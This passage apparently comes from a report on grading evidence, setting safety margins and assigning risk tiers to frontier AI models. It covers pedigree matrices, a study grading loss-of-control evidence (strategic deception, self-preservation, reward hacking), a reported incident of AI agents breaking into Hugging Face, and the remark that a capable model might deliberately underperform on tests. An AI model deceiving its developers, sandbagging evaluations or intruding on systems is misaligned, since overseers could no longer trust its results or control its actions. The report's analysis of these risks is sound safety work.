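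The diagram can also mislead, because an input's influence depends on the spread that somebody gave it, and people may understate the spread of numbers they know little about. The most doubtful input was the chance of success without AI. If the analyst had said it was uncertain by a factor of two, its share of the variance would have fallen from 43% to about 6%, and it would have looked harmless. Before ignoring any low-scoring input, analysts should therefore give it a much wider spread and recalculate its influence.

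### A pedigree matrix for novice uplift

Nobody seems to have published a standard pedigree matrix for AI capability results, but PBL's criteria adapt fairly easily. The matrix below applies them to one number, the factor by which a current AI model multiplies a novice's chance of producing a dangerous virus. It adds a row for theoretical understanding, which Costanza and colleagues score but PBL's emissions matrix leaves out.

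| Criterion | What would earn a 0 | What would earn a 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Answers to general biology questions, with no known link to laboratory success | Novices attempt the dangerous work itself with the current model |
| Empirical basis | A guess by the company's staff | A controlled trial large enough to detect any effect that would change the tier |
| Method | No comparison group and no written procedure | Random assignment, an analysis plan published in advance, trained users and scorers who do not know who had AI |
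| Validation | Nobody has checked the result | Independent trials and records of real attempts give a similar answer |
| Theoretical understanding | No explanation of why the model helps or fails to help | A tested account of what stops novices, which correctly predicts how new models affect them |

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues might score (2, 3, 3, 1, 1), in the order of the rows. Its proxy score is lower because it used harmless tasks and older models, its score for empirical basis because few people finished, and its method score because the decision to pool the results came late. There is little independent work to check the result against, and no theory predicts how much a better model would help. Another reader could easily move several of these scores by a point.

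In NUSAP form, the pooled result would read: 1.4; times the success rate with the internet alone; 0.74 to 2.62; probably low for current models; (2, 3, 3, 1, 1). Readers can learn from the fourth part that the number may be out of date and is probably too low, which they couldn't learn from the interval alone.

The computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues might score (1, 4, 3, 1, 1). It found a clear effect, but on written and coding problems, which are a weaker proxy for making a virus.

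### What an average leaves out

Both studies score 10 out of 20, a strength of 0.5, although one measured roughly the right thing with too few people and the other got a clear answer to a less relevant question. The average alone does not show which problem each study had.

The average also treats the scores as quantities, which is the same mistake as multiplying the ranks in a risk matrix. If a score of 4 counted as 6, the computer study would lead by 12 to 10. If a score of 1 counted as 0.5, the laboratory trial would lead by 9 to 8.5. Both changes keep the scores in the same order, and the matrix gives no reason to prefer one change to the other.

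Costanza and colleagues accept that their grade is a "suggestive index, and not a measured quantity", but defend it as a convenient gauge, provided that nobody builds elaborate calculations on it. The grade is reasonable for deciding which of 50 inputs to check first. It is a poor basis for a tier because it averages the scores, so a company could offset a low score for a bad proxy by running a larger trial with the same proxy. A tier rule could instead set a minimum for each criterion, which requires only the order of the scores, and publishing all five scores takes little more space than publishing their average.

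### Turning low scores into wider ranges

Some databases for life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw material to waste, convert pedigree scores into extra variance. Each low score adds an uncertainty factor, and the analyst combines the factors with the spread of the data. For two independent sources of uncertainty, with factors *f*₁ and *f*₂:

ln(combined factor) = √[(ln *f*₁)² + (ln *f*₂)²]

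Widening the range helps because people who use a number in a later calculation often drop the notes about its quality, but they have to keep its range. A wider range would also stop a precise result based on a poor proxy from looking more reliable than it is.

Widening an interval does not correct an estimate that is too high. The estimate in the study by Zhang and colleagues was 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, or roughly a factor of 1.6 either way. Suppose an analyst adds a factor of two, a figure invented for this example, because written problems are a weak proxy for laboratory work. The combined factor is about 2.3, and the interval becomes 1.8 to 9.6. It still excludes 1.42, the estimate from the trial that involved physical work, and its upper end is now even further from that estimate. AI probably helps less in a laboratory than at a computer, so the analyst should have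 lowered the estimate as well as widening the interval.

The factor of two also needs a source. An analyst with thousands of measurements can compare old estimates with later, better ones to learn how far wrong the weaker ones tend to be, but nobody can do this for AI catastrophes. Without that record, an analyst who makes the conversion is claiming to know how wrong a proxy might be without knowing how good it is. Costanza and colleagues keep spread and grade separate, which is the safer practice for AI. An analyst can still test the effect of a weak proxy by trying several adjustments and seeing whether the tier changes.

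### Nineteen studies of loss of control

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a pedigree exercise for AI risk. It grades 19 studies that bear on whether developers could lose control of AI systems that act on their own. Published threat models supplied eight properties that a system might need for this to happen, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 assessments in total.

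Each assessment has scores for three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether the study measures the property it claims to. Content validity is whether it covers all the important parts of that property. External validity is whether the finding would hold outside the experiment. Three of the researchers independently rated each kind "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority rating became the score.

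Fixed rules then turned the scores into a verdict. A study with any "insufficient" score counts as speculative. A study with at least two "reasonable" scores makes the property "highly plausible" if it found evidence for it and "highly implausible" if it found evidence against it. The remaining studies count as "weakly" one or the other. Further rules combine the studies of each property. Uuk and colleagues also estimated how the verdicts would change if the scorers were stricter or more lenient:

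| Property | Assessments | Strict | Actual | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
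| Self-preservation | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Goal misgeneralisation means pursuing a goal that worked in training but is not the one the developers wanted, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how training rewards a model.

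The label "weakly plausible", which sums up the evidence for loss of control, means that some evidence supports the risk but has serious limitations. It is not a probability, though a casual reader could easily take it to mean "unlikely", just as readers can misread the IPCC's "low confidence". The label also has to describe both the direction of the evidence and its quality. A phrase such as "some evidence for, of low quality" would be clumsier but harder to misread.

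The verdict is also based on older models. Uuk and colleagues stopped looking for studies in August 2025, so they did not assess any incidents from 2026, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They acknowledge that the systems they covered are behind the current frontier and that several of the properties were growing stronger.

### How strictness changes a verdict

Situational awareness is the only property for which stricter scoring reverses the verdict. It is a model's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances, including whether someone is testing it. Three assessments found evidence for it and three found evidence against it. A model that recognises a test question may understand its situation or may only have memorised the question from its training data, and Uuk and colleagues think the supporting studies do not distinguish between these explanations.

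Stricter scoring makes the verdict firmer here. Phuong and colleagues (2025) found that models failed tests of situational awareness, and theirs was the only one of the 19 studies to reach a "highly" verdict on any property. Under the rules, weaker evidence from studies on the other side keeps the overall verdict at "weakly implausible". If stricter scorers rated those studies "insufficient", the overall verdict would become "highly implausible".

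The strict verdict depends on the same scorers still rating the study by Phuong and colleagues "reasonable" on both construct and content validity. They chose each rating by two votes to one. If one more scorer had chosen "caution" on either, the study would have counted as only "weakly implausible", and no study in the exercise would have had a stronger verdict.

Some of the lenient verdicts also do not seem to follow from the published rules. Under them, even a weak study that finds evidence against strategic deception should rule out "highly plausible", and one study did find such evidence. More lenient scoring would give that study more weight. Written rules are useful because they make these problems possible to find, but judgement is still needed.

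The strictness of the scoring could affect a tier more than any single study. If a company required evidence of situational awareness before tightening its safeguards, a strict scorer would conclude that the evidence pointed firmly against situational awareness, while a lenient one would find some reason to act. The company should therefore set its standard before scoring, and also publish the verdicts under stricter and more lenient standards.

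### Do scorers agree?

Pedigree scores are partly subjective, and PBL lists this among the method's typical weaknesses, along with a lack of settled guidelines for good practice. PBL also warns that the results of a related method, which examines assumptions, may depend on who takes part and how the facilitator runs the session.

Uuk and colleagues publish every individual score, so anyone can check how well their scorers agreed. All three gave the same score in 45 of 75 cases, or 60%. But they chose "caution" 79% of the time, so they would often have agreed by luck. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. Pairs of scorers agreed 72.9% of the time, and random scoring in the same proportions would have produced 64.2% agreement:

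kappa = (0.729 − 0.642) ÷ (1 − 0.642) ≈ 0.24

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Uuk and colleagues call 0.24 "fair" and argue that it is misleadingly low because one category was so common. Another measure, designed for such cases, gives 0.67. They also note that only two of the 75 cases included both a "reasonable" and an "insufficient" score.

Their defence is correct but incomplete, because the verdicts depend heavily on the scores other than "caution". The final scores included 12 of these, and the three scorers were unanimous on only two. They mostly agreed that studies were middling but disagreed about which ones were better or worse. They may also not have scored fully independently, because all three had access to AI-generated lists of possible problems.

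*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes BenchRisk, a scheme for grading AI benchmarks. When five people used it to score one benchmark, kappa was higher, at 0.53. The two figures are not strictly comparable, and the five people had helped to create BenchRisk, but its questions probably explain part of the difference. A scorer decides whether a benchmark's makers have taken a specific precaution, such as keeping the correct answers private, which is easier to agree on than whether a study has "reasonable" construct validity. A pedigree matrix for AI could likewise use criteria such as "an independent team repeated the trial", which is easier to check than "well validated".

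### BenchRisk's five dimensions

McGregor and colleagues studied 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a real decision, along with 196 precautions. They grouped the problems under five dimensions: comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity, which is how well a benchmark stays useful over time.

Each problem has a severity between 0 and 1, and its likelihood starts at 1. Precautions reduce one or both, and the benchmark earns points for the risk they remove. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like may tune their models to it. This problem has a severity of 0.8. Limiting the number of runs cuts the problem's likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points. McGregor and colleagues then convert the totals to a scale from 0 to 100.

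Most benchmarks did badly on longevity. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, scored 86 for consistency but 4 for longevity. McGregor and colleagues think the main reason is that academic researchers publish their data so that others can repeat their work. Publishing also lets the questions and answers into later models' training data. NUSAP's standard criteria do not cover this kind of decay. A pedigree for an AI result should therefore carry a date, and evaluators should score it again when a new model appears. OpenAI's second set of browser flaws for Astra was an attempt to restore a test's quality.

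BenchRisk reports each benchmark's lowest dimension score beside its average. WinoGrande's average of 51 looks moderate, but its lowest score is 4. BenchRisk still multiplies subjective estimates of severity and likelihood, though, so small differences between benchmarks mean little. Its highest average, 74, went to AILuminate, a safety benchmark that shares at least one author with BenchRisk. McGregor and colleagues also plan to let benchmark makers score their own work without supplying evidence, reasoning that the makers know it best. That would rely too much on trust for a system that decides which safeguards a company must pay for.

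### A single grade for strength of knowledge

The risk researchers Roger Flage and Terje Aven proposed a simpler scheme in 2009. An assessor states a probability or a range, then gives the knowledge behind it a single grade of strong, moderate or weak. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, recommend this for AI, with assessors describing their methods, data, assumptions and theory before they choose the grade. Tekhdi and Aven (2023), in *A classification system for characterizing the integrity and quality of evidence*, also treat data, assumptions and models as evidence.

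Current practice falls well short of this. Wilson and colleagues reviewed research that tests AI hiring tools for unfairness. Only one of 21 common measures could express uncertainty as a probability, and 75% of the results came with no estimate of how much they might vary. In NUSAP terms, most of the results had a numeral and a unit but no spread, so they were incomplete even without considering pedigree.

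Wilson and colleagues say that a grade of "weak" is not a criticism of the assessor. A careful team with little data should call its knowledge weak, even though its assessment might be better than that of a careless team with more data and stronger knowledge. NUSAP partly mixes the strength of the knowledge with the quality of the assessment, because a rigorous method raises the strength of a number even if the data remain poor. For AI tiers, outsiders need to know both. If the knowledge is weak because a company did sloppy tests, the regulator can tell it to repeat them, but repeating them will not help if the company did everything it could.

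A single grade is easier to print beside a tier than five scores, and officials are more likely to read it. But the word "weak" isn't enough for a company to know what to improve or for an outsider to know what to challenge. The two schemes work well together if the tier label shows the single grade and the published assessment includes all five pedigree scores.

### Risks that nobody can test safely

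No study in the exercise by Uuk and colleagues scored better than "caution" for external validity. They suggest that, for the most dangerous properties, a high score may be impossible without irresponsible experiments. To learn whether a model could copy itself across the internet and survive attempts to remove it, researchers would have to let it try. Biological weapons pose the same problem, since no ethical trial could have novices make a pandemic virus.

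A uniform standard of evidence would therefore be biased against such risks. A regulator that acted only on evidence scoring 3 or more on every criterion might tighten safeguards against phishing, which researchers can study on volunteers, but never against the dangers that could do the most harm. Uuk and colleagues recommend adjusting expectations of evidence to the kind of risk. They regard weak evidence as a reason to look for better evidence, not to dismiss the danger.

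A company could also use this argument as an excuse, blaming every low score on the limits of safe testing. One remedy is to publish the highest score that responsible research could reach beside the actual one. On the matrix for novice uplift, the highest scores might be 3 for proxy, using harmless procedures that experts have shown to be equally hard, and 3 for validation, using independent trials but no real attacks. The other three criteria could still reach 4, for a total of 18 out of 20. The laboratory trial scored 10, so safety limits account for only two of the ten missing points. Researchers could earn most of the rest by repeating the trial with newer models and more people, and by finding out which steps stop novices and why.

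For a model with hidden goals, the gap might be mostly unavoidable, so the first evidence may come from accidents rather than experiments. OpenAI's agents carried out a real attack when they broke into Hugging Face, so the incident would score highly as a measure of what such agents can do outside a test environment. It would score poorly for method because nobody had controlled the conditions or planned a comparison. Assessors using a matrix designed only for planned studies could leave out such an incident or mark it down as an anecdote. An AI pedigree scheme should have a separate matrix for incidents, with criteria such as how complete the logs are, whether outsiders have examined them and whether anyone has reproduced the behaviour safely.

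## Safety margins and the burden of proof

A company has to put a model in a tier even when it is uncertain about the risk. It can allow for that uncertainty with a safety margin, a deliberate gap between the level that triggers safeguards and the level it considers dangerous. The size of the gap determines where the burden of proof lies. With no margin, a model stays in the lower tier until there is evidence that it has passed the dangerous level, whereas a large margin places it in the higher tier until there is evidence that it is well below that level.

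### Three rules for one limit

Suppose a model needs the higher tier when some measure of its risk is above a limit, *t*. The company has a range from *l* to *u* and uses the midpoint, (*l* + *u*) ÷ 2, as its estimate, *e*. It could choose the higher tier under any of these conditions, where *m* is a margin fixed in advance:

midpoint rule: *e* > *t*

upper-bound rule: *u* > *t*

fixed-margin rule: *e* > *t* − *m*

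Suppose the risk limit is 1% and two models have risk estimates with the same midpoint, 0.8%. Evaluators know the first model well and put its risk between 0.7% and 0.9%. They know much less about the second and put its risk between 0.1% and 1.5%.

| Rule | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | Lower tier | Lower tier |
| Upper bound | Lower tier | Higher tier |
| Fixed margin of 0.1 points | Lower tier | Lower tier |
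| Fixed margin of 0.3 points | Higher tier | Higher tier |

Only the upper-bound rule treats the two models differently. A fixed margin adds the same caution to both, so it is either too strict for the well-understood model or too lax for the less understood one.

The upper-bound rule adds a margin, *h*, equal to half the width of the range. Since *u* = *e* + *h*, the condition *u* > *t* is the same as *e* > *t* − *h*. A company could use only part of this margin, with the rule *e* > *t* − *kh*. Setting *k* to 0 gives the midpoint rule, and setting it to 1 gives the upper-bound rule. If the errors follow a bell curve and the range leaves a 5% chance at each end, a model that the midpoint rule places in the lower tier can have up to a 50% chance of being over the limit. That chance falls to at most about 21% with *k* at 0.5, and at most 5% with *k* at 1.

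These percentages are only as reliable as the range. The probability of the five-step biological attack might be anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in 32, so the margin has to be a factor instead of a number of percentage points. The middle estimate of a range that wide would have to be below about one in 56,000 for the whole range to fall below a limit of one in 1,000.

An upper-bound rule gives companies a good reason to investigate, because better tests could narrow the second model's range and return the model to the lower tier even if the midpoint stayed the same. It also gives them a reason to claim a narrow range that they can't justify.

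### The EU's margin and the Oxford buffers

Measure 4.1 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for changes in the source of the risk, such as a model becoming more capable after its assessment. It must also allow for errors in the assessment, since testers may miss some of a model's capabilities, and for attackers getting around safeguards.

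The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no size or formula. Suppose a company allows a factor of two for each of these three uncertainties. If it assumes that all three go wrong together, it divides its limit by eight. If it combines them as statisticians combine independent errors, it divides by about 3.3. A model whose estimated risk was a fifth of the limit would fail under the first calculation and pass under the second, and the company could call either margin appropriate.

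One of the Code's examples suggests a better basis for the size of the margin, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company could compare its past estimates of model capabilities with what it later learned, then set a margin that would have covered most of the errors. This would work for capabilities but not for the probability of a catastrophe, because there are no outcomes to compare with the estimates.

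Measure 4.2 of the Code allows signatories to proceed only if the risks are acceptable. They must also act if they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, which amounts to a safety margin in time. They might restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and then assess it again. The Code's preamble endorses the precautionary principle for risks that scientists lack the data to assess fully, but the only consequence stated there is that companies should extrapolate current trends when they identify risks.

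Caputo and colleagues recommend buffers that shrink as measurement error falls and grow for models in higher tiers, where a company that wants to reduce them would also face a higher burden of proof. In the formula above, *h* would depend on the measurements and *k* on the tier. Larger buffers are sensible in higher tiers because mistakes there do more harm. But measurement error may also be largest there, and the two effects together could make the buffers very wide. If one tier starts at 1% and the next at 2%, a buffer of one percentage point on the second boundary would put every model over 1% in the higher tier and leave the lower one empty.

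### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) placed the burden of proof on the company. A model could keep the ordinary safeguards, called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), only if Anthropic could show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold of dangerous capability. Anthropic had to map the plausible threats, find strong evidence that the model lacked the skills those threats required, and show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw those skills out. It also had to forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. If it could not do all this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and apply the stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

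The threshold was the ability to significantly help people who have basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one of the tests, a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

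According to *Claude 4*, a technical primer on the models, the group without Claude scored 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. The score with Opus 4 was about 2.53 times the score without Claude. This was below Anthropic's limit of 2.8 for the test, but Anthropic considered it "sufficiently close" that the company could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

The midpoint rule would have put Opus 4 in the lower tier, and a fixed margin of 0.3 would have put it in the higher one. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the range for the ratio was roughly 1.4 to 4.4, so the upper-bound rule would also have chosen the higher tier. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model in the same family, had a ratio of 1.70. If its score was equally uncertain, its range was about 0.9 to 3.1, which also includes the limit, so a strict upper-bound rule would have put it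 in the higher tier too on this test. But Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 did not approach the threshold, so in practice it used a smaller margin, whose size it did not state.

Besides the trial results, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 clearly outperformed the previous model on some related tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. After releasing the previous model, the company had decided to use stricter safeguards on the next one whether or not it had shown they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready in time and to practice running them. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky" (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

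In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg questioned how Anthropic had reached its conclusion from such tests. A margin around 2.8 can allow for noise in the scores, but a good written plan falls far short of a weapon, and the trial provided no evidence about how often such plans lead to one.

### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025 OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and run code for users, as High for biological and chemical risk, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed that threshold.

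OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed results. On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, the model did no better than earlier ones, although all the models beat the average human score of 40%. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than any earlier model but worse than the median expert, who scored 42%. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, gave the model ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The model answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5.

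OpenAI also asked seven experts to try the model. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Less experienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and the model made mistakes that could set semi-experienced people back by months. But the experts worried about a persistent novice with resources.

OpenAI's main reason was that its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and a series of minor gains could together carry a model over the threshold. This is a good reason to compare each model with more than just the one before. Ten successive gains of 10% multiply an ability by about 2.6, even though each gain looks unimportant on its own.

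One OpenAI employee told Fortune (*OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development*, 2025) that a release without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic weapons, agreed, and its *Risky Business* praised the classification as a model for other developers. But OpenAI said it had "decided" to take a precautionary approach, whereas Anthropic's policy specified in advance what would happen if the company could not show that a model was below the threshold. An outsider with the same test results could therefore have predicted Anthropic's decision more easily than OpenAI's.

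### What later evidence showed

Later evidence did not settle whether either model had crossed its threshold. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, models from the same period did not significantly increase the number of novices who completed the core laboratory tasks. This suggests that the ratio of 2.53 for written plans overstated how much AI helped with practical work. But the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect, so it did not show that either company had been wrong to take precautions.

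Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* had allowed for a return to weaker safeguards if further tests showed Opus 4 was below the threshold. More capable models soon made that question less important. OpenAI made the same precautionary choice for GPT-5 the following month. In its later system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic similarly says it will "treat" the model as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons, and it keeps the ASL-3 protections.

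*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's 2026 changes to its policy, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which models have enough biological knowledge to pass the readily available tests, but there is too little evidence to make a strong public case that the risk is high. Anthropic had anticipated this in a footnote to its 2025 policy, which allowed for "a substantial period" when it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule it out. The precaution was meant to be provisional but has become normal.

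### Judging by the worst case

Decision theorists have proposed rules for choosing when nobody can agree on the probabilities. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published the best-known one in 1989. The decision-maker starts with a set of probability distributions, calculates each option's expected value under every distribution, and chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

The earlier company values a release at $10 billion and puts the cost of a catastrophe at $1 trillion. Its experts' probabilities of a catastrophe run from 0.1% to 3%. The release is worth $10 billion − $1 billion = $9 billion at 0.1%, and $10 billion − $30 billion = −$20 billion at 3%. Withholding the model is worth $0 at either probability, so under the theory the company should withhold it. In this case, the upper-bound rule with a limit of 1% gives the same answer.

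The rule also explains the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn, because each has a better worst case than its alternative. A bet on red has a known one-third chance of winning, while a bet on black could have none. A bet on "black or yellow" has a known two-thirds chance, while one on "red or yellow" could have as little as one third.

The main objection to the rule is that the most pessimistic distribution alone determines the decision. If ten more experts joined the panel and all said 0.1%, the company would still withhold the model. Defenders of the rule can reply that the set should include only probabilities that informed people take seriously, but they must then settle who counts as informed. The rule can also favour release. A model that finds software flaws can help security teams repair them, so the worst case from withholding it may be worse than the worst case from releasing it.

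### Asking for more confidence when the stakes are higher

Brian Hill's 2013 rule avoids some of this pessimism by applying the widest of its nested sets of probabilities only when the stakes are highest. This is a reason for the Oxford buffers to grow with the tier, since mistakes in higher tiers do more damage.

Hill's theory leaves the decision-maker to choose how much confidence each level of stakes requires. A company could give itself an easier test by declaring the stakes moderate. Catastrophic risks raise a further problem. If every release of an advanced model might conceivably contribute to a catastrophe, then every release has the highest stakes, and the rule becomes the worst-case rule applied to the widest set.

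Hill's rule is more useful for separating the stages of a release, such as a staff trial and a public launch. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, is a further stage. It needs even stronger evidence because anyone can then copy the weights and the company cannot take them back.

### Looking for a policy that holds up

Lempert and colleagues favour robust decision making as an alternative to predict-then-act. Analysts first find the futures in which each policy fails, often with computer simulations, and then look for a policy that does acceptably well across most futures. They often measure a policy by its regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best policy for that future.

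The table below gives invented values, in billions of dollars, for three ways of handling a new model.

| Policy | Model is harmless | Model is dangerous, vetting works | Model is dangerous, vetting fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 10 | −90 | −90 |
| Release to vetted users | 7 | −5 | −60 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the analysts consider only the first two futures. Releasing to everyone has a largest regret of $90 billion, because the model might be dangerous. Withholding has a largest regret of $10 billion, because the model might be harmless. Releasing to vetted users has a largest regret of only $5 billion, so it is the most robust policy. Under the worst-case rule, the analysts would withhold the model, because withholding loses nothing and a vetted release could lose $5 billion.

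When the third future is added, the vetted release has a largest regret of $60 billion, and withholding becomes the most robust policy. The main objection to this approach is that the result depends on which futures the analysts include, and nobody can list them all. Engineers who plan a water supply can at least simulate rivers and reservoirs with well-tested models, but nobody has a comparable model of how an AI release might lead to a pandemic.

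Even so, the exercise shows that the company most needs to know whether the vetting works, since everything in the example depends on it. The company can test that much more easily than it can estimate the probability of a catastrophe. It could also begin with a small vetted release and decide beforehand what evidence would lead it to expand or stop the release.

### Making understanding part of the decision

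All these rules assume that decision-makers understand the evidence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this is no longer a safe assumption. Engineers used to learn a system well by writing a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. Now they have less time, and AI can write a document that looks coherent even if nobody has understood the problem.

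Barrett and colleagues would require two further documents. The first explains why the available understanding is enough for the decision. Its writers must identify the evidence behind each claim, justify any simplifications, and compare the argument with what people in other fields know. In the second, the decision-maker claims to understand the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the consequences of the decision, and why this is the right decision to be considering. The decision-maker might have to explain the argument without AI assistance, or find the flaw in plausible AI-generated reasoning.

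The most useful part for risk tiers is a list of what the decision-maker does not understand, with a note on whether the decision depends on each gap. If it does, the decision-maker has to resolve the gap, give good reasons for trusting someone else's understanding, or decline to decide. For Opus 4, the list might have included the link between a good written plan and success in a laboratory. Anthropic understood that link only partly, and the tier depended on it.

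Four people tried the method for 12 weeks on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. They began with Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 model could not scheme, or secretly work against its developers. They found serious objections they could not answer. They then added controls to their design and changed the question from whether to use the agent to whether to invest in more controls and evidence.

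This is encouraging because a lack of understanding led to a smaller decision instead of a guess. But the team designed the tests of understanding and never gave them to a decision-maker. The trial therefore does not show that the method would catch an executive who had misunderstood the evidence, or that a company in a hurry would take the forms seriously.

### Do safety frameworks claim too much?

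Some critics think AI companies know far too little to justify their decisions. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examines frameworks that five companies published between December 2023 and March 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, published the essay as its authors' own view.

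Collman and colleagues begin by pointing out that a test score shows only the minimum a model can do, partly because a capable model might deliberately do badly. The companies' frameworks often treat the score as a full measure of the model's ability. To illustrate this, Collman and colleagues add the missing doubt to the companies' sentences. For example, they insert "we believe" into Anthropic's statement that its ASL-2 standard was appropriate for its current models.

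Collman and colleagues also object to how the frameworks deal with dangers that nobody has identified or understood. Anthropic's policy left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company did not understand the danger well enough, but the same policy required a compelling case that no untested threat carried substantial risk. They point out that not understanding a danger is no reason to think it is small. I think this is the most convincing part of their case.

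They want companies to estimate the total risk, including risk from dangers nobody has thought of, and to say how reliable their safeguards are and how much risk they will accept. They acknowledge that some of these numbers would be guesses. A company should then stop if the risk is too high, or explain why the risk is worth taking. They suspect that companies avoid such estimates because honest ones would make continued development look reckless.

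OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since replaced the framework versions discussed in the essay, and part of its criticism now applies less. When companies placed models in higher tiers as a precaution in 2025, they treated a lack of proof as a reason for stricter safeguards, as they should if test scores show only the minimum a model can do. But precautionary placement works only for dangers that already have a threshold, so it does not address the essay's point about unidentified dangers.

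One objection to the essay is that demanding proof of safety would block nearly everything. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one use in a million leads to disaster, a company would need about three million independent trials without a disaster. The trials would also have to resemble real use so closely that running them would be almost the same as releasing the model. No number of trials could rule out a danger that nobody knows how to recognise.

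This reply is right about proof, but Collman and colleagues ask for estimates and limits, which a company could provide without proving anything. They would also accept these requirements blocking a great deal of AI development, because they think superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would most likely end in disaster if anyone built it now. The disagreement is therefore about how bad the worst outcome could be and how much would be lost by waiting. Someone who expects extinction will accept a much longer delay than someone who expects limited, repairable harm.

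Companies may drop a burden of proof that nobody can meet. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic may have been unable to meet its highest standards alone. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment of the new policy by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. That is true, but it could also excuse almost any retreat from a commitment. A burden of proof that rises with the stakes and with how hard a decision is to reverse would be easier to keep than a uniform one, and harder to dismiss as impossible.

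### When a high tier means danger or ignorance

Precaution has direct drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledged that its ASL-3 filters would sometimes block legitimate requests, such as harmless questions from biologists, and would need extra computing power, although it expected both effects to be limited. To reduce the blocking of legitimate requests, it exempted some organisations from certain filters after checking them.

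Precaution also makes the tier less informative. Suppose a company puts ten models in its highest tier. Two have a 95% chance of having crossed the threshold. The other eight have a 10% chance each, and the company put them there as a precaution. On average, 2.7 of the ten have crossed it (2 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.1), so someone who takes the tier as a finding of danger will be wrong about most of them. If several of these models then cause no harm, people may conclude that the company exaggerates, and take less notice when it has found real danger. Ratings can be ambiguous in the same way. For example, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August 2026 because of increased uncertainty.

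A precautionary tier can also weaken a company's incentive to investigate whether a model is dangerous. When the safeguards are new and expensive, the company gains a lot by showing that a model does not need them. Once every leading model has them, the company gains little from a large trial that might only confirm the current tier, so it can remain uncertain for years with little harm to itself. But it still needs to know, because safeguards that are good enough for a model that might help a novice may be too weak for one that certainly does.

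When an AI system is placed in a higher risk tier as a precaution, a regulator could set a review date and require the company to name the evidence that would settle whether the system belongs there. If that evidence were still missing at the review, the safeguards would stay in place, but the company would have to explain what it had done to obtain it.

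## One model assessed under each scheme

Suppose a company has built an AI model, Model H, that might help somebody carry out a biological attack. The company assesses only one outcome, an attack that kills at least 100,000 people, so the severity stays fixed. Three experts put the yearly probability of such an attack with the model's help at 0.1%, 0.5% and 3%. The company has two risk tiers, and it puts a model in the higher one, which has stricter safeguards, if the probability is above 1%.

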